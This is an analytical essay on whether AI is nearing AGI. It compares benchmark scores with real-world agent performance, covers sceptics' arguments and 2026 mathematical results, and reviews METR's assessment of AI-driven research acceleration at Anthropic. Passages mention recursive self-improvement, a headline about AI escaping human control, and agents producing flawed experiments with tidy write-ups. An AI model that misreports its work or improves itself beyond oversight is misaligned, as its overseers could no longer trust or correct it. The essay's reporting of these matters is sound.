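Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* quotes unnamed Google insiders who said before the launch that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work, especially on certain coding tasks. Google said it was inaccurate to call the model underperforming, and another employee denied that it struggled with messy real-world code.

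### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes or seventeen hours

In November the technology writer Ramez Naam converted these figures to METR's measure in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, estimating that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Readers of the METR graph had a very different impression. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes AI in April as able to do 17 hours of human work, and mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more.

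Some of that difference arises because the 17-hour figure is for a 50% success rate. Naam uses an 80% success rate on both sides and still finds that the real task length is 33 times shorter than the benchmarks suggest for OpenAI's models and 41 times shorter for Google's. Those ratios imply benchmark figures of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

Naam derived those nine and six hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, not from METR's measurements. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so if the index overrates a model by five points relative to METR's tasks, the gap halves. METR's direct measurement of Claude Mythos Preview gave a shorter 80% horizon, which Naam puts at four hours and METR's own page puts at about three.

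Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This is reasonable because no agent can complete an impossible task, and such tasks matter most at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it must succeed on all the others. Naam did not make the same allowance for Google, so his two figures are not strictly comparable.

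OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's curve to the first two, assuming the tasks are three and six hours long.

| OpenAI's research agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

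The October result is close to Naam's, although it includes no allowance for impossible tasks. If one request in ten were impossible, the result would rise to about 28 minutes, and the gap with nine hours would still be about 19-fold. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it lies far outside the range of the tasks used to estimate it. Changing the 35% in the table by two points either way moves the 80% horizon to anywhere between 10 and 25 minutes but barely changes the 50% horizon.

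Part of the gap Naam describes may come from which people the AI is compared with. METR timed professionals who did not know the project, and an expert who did might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates refer to work inside a company whose staff know their own systems. If the full factor of ten applies, only a three- or fourfold gap remains to explain. Naam mentions this factor and correctly answers that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but the factor still leaves much less for messy work to explain.

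Another reply is that the mix of tasks keeps changing. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which could push success rates either way. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, success rates will rise even if the model hasn't improved. If they grow more ambitious and delegate harder work, the rates will understate the improvement. OpenAI's September figures give some support to the second possibility, because they show people delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often over the year.

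Naam's opponents also argue from growth rates. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic writing as Mouthy Infidel, who argues that rapid exponential growth on METR's graph, Epoch's index and a test of AI research skills implies very short timelines. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. At METR's post-2023 rate of one doubling every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would close in about 22 months.

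The dispute is therefore about whether real work is following the same trend, and the evidence in the table above is mixed. The implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's rate. The implied 80% horizon grew only by about a third. If that difference is real, agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while their failure rate on short ones falls slowly, and METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates will grow together does not hold inside OpenAI. This conclusion is tentative because the 80% figure is fragile. The comparison would be much more reliable if OpenAI published its success rates for short tasks every month, excluding impossible requests.

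Task length may be a poor summary of real work. In October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents fell 11 percentage points when the length of a task doubled, but it was 54 points lower for writing serving code than for monitoring a run. Marcus similarly argues that Mythos's 16-hour horizon in software does not show that the model can watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot. Naam's 16-minute figure has the same problem, because it averages over jobs that agents nearly always finish and jobs that they usually fail.

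### Learning on the job

Current AI models mostly lack continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge or skill from experience after training has ended, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A new employee who breaks the software build, by contrast, usually learns from the mistake within days.

Developers' substitutes for learning from experience go beyond long prompts and searchable notes. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems such as MemGPT, which manages several levels of memory, moving material in and out of the prompt as the model needs it. These methods substantially improve recall, but the memory remains largely outside the model. An agent with good notes can find in them that a certain program crashes on Tuesdays, but a year on the job does not make it a better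 programmer, and it must reread the notes each time.

The more direct method is to change the weights. This is risky because new training can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Editing single facts is easier, but Akinrele and colleagues find that models often fail to update related beliefs. For example, a model that learns that a company has moved to Madrid may still recommend restaurants near the company's old office in Paris.

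Belief-R, a test of belief revision, checks whether a model changes its conclusion when new information should change it. Many models do so unreliably, and those that revise more readily are often also more likely to change conclusions they should keep. Either fault would make an official bad at the job, and it is hard to train one out of a model without encouraging the other.

It is hard to say how fast this gap is closing, because most of the studies in the August 2026 survey tested older models and the field has no widely accepted score for learning over weeks of work. The ability score from Hendrycks and colleagues shows no progress in memory storage between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better notes and longer prompts have surely helped since then, but the argument over whether these methods can ever be enough is as much about theory as about test results.

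### Guessing

People who do not know something can say so, look it up or ask, but language models often produce a plausible answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

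In the firm's results from October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40. The one with a 4% rate gives one or two wrong answers and responds "I don't know" to the rest, so its user knows when to look elsewhere.

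The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that declined nearly every question would do very well on it. But the spread is informative because these are leading models from the same season. How often a model guesses depends a good deal on how developers train it, and more capable models don't automatically guess less. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports Google's finding that hallucinations fell by more than two-thirds with Argon, and that the model is less inclined to push ahead with tasks it cannot do. Zvi also complains that Google picks different older models for comparison so that Argon always wins, which is a reason to give more weight to the outside test.

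This gap is therefore shrinking quickly at one company but is still wide at two others. However, an agent that rarely guesses on factual questions may still fail to notice when something goes wrong in the middle of a long task. The finished-looking mistakes that OpenAI's researchers describe are of this kind, and a flawed experiment with a tidy write-up is much harder to check than a wrong date.

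### Whole projects

Most of the figures so far concern single requests, but the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on entire freelance projects. The best score is now 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the Center published its first results in October 2025.

An agent that fails 84% of projects can still do much of the work correctly, because one serious fault can spoil a whole project. A client who orders a floor plan, for example, wants the right rooms, the right dimensions and a file that opens. If a project had ten requirements and the agent met each one independently with the same probability, a pass rate of 15.8% would correspond to meeting about 83% of the requirements. Epoch AI's office trial, in which GPT-6 Astra met about two-thirds of the criteria, gave a similar impression.

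The same arithmetic suggests that the index could rise quickly. If the agent met 93% of the requirements, it would pass 48% of the projects. This is only an illustration, because real requirements are not independent and the last faults may be the hardest to remove. But an agent can improve rapidly on the parts while still scoring low on whole projects, and a sixfold rise in under a year or so is consistent with this. Of all the gaps with a published trend, this one has closed fastest in proportion, though from a very low base.

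The freelance projects still have a brief and an end, and none of them includes looking after a client for three years or finding out that the client asked for the wrong thing. Mistakes also have worse consequences in real work than in METR's tasks, as Witkin noted. An agent that deletes a customer's records may not be able to try again, as it could after deleting a test file.

### Physical work

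The gap between what AI systems know and what they can do is widest in robotics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial reasoning, and beat every other leading model. It also describes Argon controlling Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, as it learned to step on a bin's pedal and throw away soda cans. Argon first practised on a simulated copy of the bin that it had built. This is impressive because Argon was not designed specifically to control Spot, but a demonstration does not show how often the robot succeeds.

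Google DeepMind has published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, a separate model for controlling robots. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time on precise insertion, while a human-like hand with five fingers succeeded 40% of the time on a ziplock bag task. DeepMind says that work with several fingers "remains challenging" and that its robots need to move faster. The human-like hand's success rate averaged in the mid-forties across five tasks, though the robot has nearly mastered one motion and can barely do another.

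These figures are a snapshot from one company, so they cannot show how fast robots are improving. The weakness of robot hands is irrelevant to definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks, but it matters a good deal under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Much paid work, from nursing to plumbing, requires hands.

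## Can today's methods reach AGI, or is something missing?

Developers may be able to fix the weaknesses of today's agents with more computing power and more of the training they already do. Many researchers doubt this and think AGI needs at least one new idea.

### What 475 researchers thought in 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power.

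AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people took part, about 20% of them students. University staff and students made up 67% and corporate researchers 19%, so most respondents worked outside the firms that build the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% probably describes a self-selected part of the 475. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

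Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that the gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The best-known formula for scaling partly supports him. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average penalty for wrong predictions falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the penalty by about 11%, and a million times as much roughly halves it. But a small fall in the penalty can come with a large gain in what the model can do.

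Russell also objects that current methods train large feedforward circuits, which pass information through a fixed series of steps. He argues that such a circuit must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, and that it ends up like a lookup table with gaps. His example is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

Developers have changed their methods considerably since the survey. Models now write out long working before they answer. Because the circuit reads its own earlier output, it can run thousands of times on one problem, so the number of steps is no longer fixed. That weakens Russell's point about circuits but doesn't remove the gaps. Stanford's AI100 study, which reviews the field every five years, concluded in 2026 that scaling had driven the main advances but was running into limits on data and computing power. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal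 Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel thinks these limits are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards computation when a model is used. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents, accepts that scaling works but argues that its returns are diminishing and that systems of agents are a better route to AGI than one ever-larger model.

The 76% may therefore have been right about the methods of early 2025, and methods developed from them could still lead to AGI. A sceptic could reply that the new methods are expensive to scale too. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can repeat what they did, but it assumes that they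 find no cheaper way, and the cost of solving the first ARC-AGI puzzles fell steeply within a year.

### Hassabis and LeCun at Davos

Two of the field's best-known scientists said at Davos in January 2026 that today's models were not enough, but they meant rather different things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

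Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. An add-on that gave a language model lasting memory would fill one of the gaps Hassabis identified, but it would not satisfy LeCun, because he objects to the language model itself.

Both men have a stake in the answer. Hassabis leads the development of Google's Gemini models, while LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion for his alternative. Hassabis also sets an unusually high bar for AGI. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the most admired scientists and artists, and says it must come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own.

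Hassabis's list looks somewhat shorter now than it did in January. Models have improved greatly at reasoning and at working out the rules of unfamiliar games from a few moves, but much less clearly at lasting memory. LeCun has not softened his view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he was still calling large language models a dead end. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, LeCun mocked the idea that superintelligence had arrived, since there were still no "level-5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while carmakers have billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years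 of training, and another that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. Both replies are fair, but existing driverless taxis operate only in chosen areas, so LeCun's claim that there are no level-5 cars still holds.

### Does predicting text produce a model of the world?

LeCun argues that people plan by predicting what their actions will do and choosing the one with the best expected result. An agent therefore needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to predict what happens next. Language models learn to predict the next word in human writing, which leaves out most of what everybody already knows, such as what happens to a full cup when someone tilts it. LeCun concludes that no amount of text can supply a world model.

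The AAAI report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI similarly argues that an agent that only observes the world typically learns which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. But it accepts that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes.

Marcus agrees with LeCun about what is missing. In a 2025 essay on world models, he pointed out that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. He takes this as evidence that they have no stable internal record of the board. He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. Similarly, 61.8% of those who answered in the AAAI survey thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

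Whether prediction can produce a world model is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on small models whose training data they control completely. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a disc, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So a model can build an internal representation of the board because doing so helps it predict the next move.

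In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can perform a task well without learning an accurate picture of the world. They trained a model on taxi routes in New York, and it gave almost perfectly valid turn-by-turn directions. But the street map implied by its answers made no sense and included roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a human driver with an accurate map in mind would have found a detour.

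These experiments contradict the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a model of anything, but they support the weaker claim that the resulting models can be patchy in ways ordinary tests do not reveal. The argument is also partly out of date, because leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, and reinforcement learning exposes them to the results of their own actions.

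LeCun's alternative also has gaps. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each scene in a video into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of individual leaves. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero showing that, under certain conditions, one version of JEPA recovers the hidden variables that cause its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. One condition is that those variables follow a bell curve, and no other distribution works within the class of worlds the theorem covers.

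The researchers tested this with a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the learned variables explained about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the variables never explained more than 50%. This is a drawback for a method meant for working robots, which spend most of their time on a narrow set of useful movements. LeCun may be right about what language models lack, but his proposed alternative is at a much earlier stage of development.

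### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal expects something, acts, sees the result and adjusts, which a language model with fixed weights cannot do. Sutton also said that predicting text has no goal in the ordinary sense, so the model gets no feedback from the world on whether one reply was better than another.

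Sutton's view surprised many people because he wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that supporters of scaling like to quote. It argues from the history of AI that general methods which take advantage of more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models belong partly to the second group because they depend on human writing. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

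Patel objected that developers already train models by trial and error on problems that have right answers. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out what follows from a set of assumptions is computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. Developers can also retrain a model every few months instead of having it learn constantly. This works for knowledge that many customers share, but it does much less for what one agent has learned about one office, which the developer may never see and the client may not want to hand over.

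Chollet's objection is that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns a skill, allowing for what it knew at the start. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words. A model trained on a trillion words sees nearly 7,000 times as many, so by his definition its fluency is less impressive than the person's.

A reasonable reply is that developers pay for pretraining only once. If the finished model then learns each new task from a handful of examples, an employer has no reason to care how much text it needed beforehand, just as it doesn't matter that a human recruit's abilities took millions of years to evolve. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models are starting to learn this way in small games with fixed rules. Chollet's argument is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but it still has some force because the improvement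 appeared on a kind of test that developers could practise for.

### A proof that learning cannot produce AGI

These arguments all rest on judgements about evidence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her co-authors tried to settle the matter with a theorem. They used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is intractable if that work grows so fast that no realistic computer could handle large cases.

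They define a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. She must find an algorithm A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of humanlike behaviours in s, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 5 of 100 possible replies are humanlike, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the algorithm has to do only slightly better. The engineer's search for the algorithm is also allowed to fail sometimes. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the task easier than real engineering, so that a proof that even this task is intractable would also apply to real engineering.

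The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve the task could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In this problem, the solver receives a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. The solver is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true.

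If a general learning machine existed, the solver could feed it the examples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would show that the second was. The machine would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Theorists believe no efficient method can do that, and if they are right, no such machine exists.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but rejects the step that connects it to human behaviour. The machine in the proof has to learn from any examples a computer can efficiently generate. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that human behaviour is a particular, highly structured source of examples. Records of people playing chess, for instance, contain almost no illegal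 moves. A machine could learn from human data and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction would disappear.

To show that the proof is flawed, he replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to recognise these pictures is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

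Computer scientists make the same distinction between a class of problems and its members. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is hard in general but easy when each clause has only two terms. Likewise, learning can be hard for some sources of data without being hard for human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour and would have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a design good at a given kind of data. Image networks, for example, succeed partly because their design suits natural images.

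One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that produce unlearnable data, such as the scrambled output of a cryptographic function. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long procedures. Learning becomes much easier if the data include the intermediate steps.

His reply seems decisive against the proof as published. He does not claim that human behaviour can feasibly be learned, and it may still be too hard to learn for some other reason. Even if the theorem were sound, it would apply only to learning to imitate people from examples of what they do. A system that learns by trial and error to produce correct proofs or working software could meet a definition of AGI based on economic value without behaving much like a person.

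### The mathematics of 2026

The best new evidence against the sceptics is a series of mathematical results that began in May 2026. Five of these results bear most directly on the sceptics' arguments.

| Result | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | How many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | More than Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 |
| Jacobian conjecture (by July) | Must a certain kind of polynomial map have a polynomial inverse? | No, in three or more dimensions |
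| Yang–Mills (October) | Is the theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers mathematically well defined in four dimensions? | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Do the important zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers spread out, all lie on one line? | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication (November) | How fast does the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grow? | As n^2.25 |

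An internal OpenAI model found the unit distance counterexample, and OpenAI also produced the Yang–Mills and matrix results. Anthropic's Fable model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July that this counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the Riemann proof with the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the code through several checkers within a day and confirmed it.

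The matrix and unit distance results are particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat what people have written, because both contradicted informed opinion. Many specialists expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to be 2, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), and Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80 years.

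Marcus and his co-authors make a subtler charge, that AI only recombines existing techniques, and the evidence for it is better in some cases than in others. An expert committee accepted the Yang–Mills proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. In October OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford found in the proof many things that people "had toyed with" but never put together. But his first impression of the full Riemann proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, was that it seemed to use completely different ideas.

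Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*), supports him. Alpöge began with two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, one of them new, and steered Claude towards the right full-scale version. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He says one of its suggestions, about how long a chain of a certain construction should be, would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. These results defeat the popular objection that AI produces nothing novel. Most human mathematics also recombines earlier techniques, so if this counts as recombination, the word no longer distinguishes machines from people.

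They also defeat the objection that language models cannot sustain a long argument. LeCun gave a mathematical version in talks from 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of still being right. If e is one in a thousand and n is 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. By the same reasoning, if each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million.

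The formula is correct, but it wrongly assumes that every error is fatal. An error is fatal only if it goes unnoticed, and Lean rejects any faulty step immediately, so the system can try again. This checking made long reasoning possible. That result partly vindicates Marcus, since Lean is the kind of rule-following program he wants to combine with neural networks. The proof also provides little evidence of how well a model reasons over millions of steps without such a checker.

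AI has not yet met Hassabis's higher bar of posing breakthrough conjectures itself. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and people chose every problem in the table. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that deciding which questions matter will become the scarce skill in mathematics. AI also lags in explaining its results. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. People may well extract the reasons later, but for now the AI has supplied a proof without an explanation that others can use.

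### Beyond problems that a computer can check

The mathematical results do not resolve Sutton's objection about learning on the job. In mathematics, a Lean library is an almost ideal substitute for such learning because every result in it is correct, permanent and ready for reuse. After a year in a tax office, someone knows which forms people misread and which colleague to ask, and much of that knowledge is out of date, disputed or unwritten. An agent can keep notes on such things, but no program can verify that the notes are correct.

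The results also don't show whether AI can handle messy goals, where it is unclear what would count as success. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is extremely hard, but success is clearly defined, which is not true of improving a school. According to an Understanding AI article, AI could go on solving the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, which sells AI models, thinks this underrates what has happened. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that the Riemann proof exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. Other fields also need specialist knowledge, context and know-how, he says, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". But if raw intelligence no longer holds these systems back, then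 context and know-how do, and Sutton says a system has to learn those from experience.

So the disagreement between Wang and Sutton is narrower than it looks. Wang thinks developers can supply context to a model that is already clever enough, while Sutton thinks acquiring context is most of what intelligence is for. The failures of OpenAI's research agents fit Sutton's view somewhat better, because the agents do worst when they build things that other people rely on. But those agents are improving quickly, and nobody has shown that they must stop before they reach the level of a competent employee. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six missing abilities, including reliability and planning, and wrongly says that language models have made no progress on any of them. METR's time horizons have grown at 80% reliability as well as at 50%, which is progress on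 reliability at least.

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he draws the boundary there. Much of government, management, friendship and science falls outside it, but a large part of AI research falls inside, because developers can usually measure whether a new training method produces a better model. If that is right, AI might help to find the ideas that Hassabis, LeCun and Sutton say are missing.

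## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to close the gap?

Estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI usually extend past trends, and people did almost all the research behind those trends. If AI takes over much of that research, the old pace is no longer a good guide. A gap that would take 20 years to close at the old pace would take 10 if the pace doubled and stayed there, and less if it kept rising.

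The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn, with little or no human work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its own trend points that way, given enough computing power, but that it has not reached that point and the outcome is not inevitable. AI helps more with some parts of building a new model than with others. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that programmers may soon never need to write a line of code, but that it could be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

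### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until this autumn, nearly all the evidence about AI research automation came from the companies themselves. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and AI agent spending, internal surveys, and records of how efficient its training had become. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes long extracts.

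METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

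Including Anthropic's unreleased models changes the result. A graph of its public models alone can be read as one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the technical document it published with Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because METR included these models.

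METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. That computing power kept growing, but each tenfold increase brings a roughly similar improvement, so steady growth produces only steady progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

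If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.1 for its high one.

This helps reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central numbers are compatible with that. But METR also read a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

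Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

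The public can check very little of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he says that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would show others how to go faster.

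Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 figure by testing Anthropic's released models, but they cannot check the 80%. Still, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Doubling the pace is hard because research usually brings diminishing returns and much of past progress came from extra computing power. The fact that investigators changed their minds after seeing the private data is better evidence than a company's press release, though METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

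### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and because a gain in one person's speed is not the same as a gain in the company's.

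METR has reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but METR has had difficulty repeating the trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the new results probably understate the speed-up. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) replied that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to be much use in judging the level of risk.

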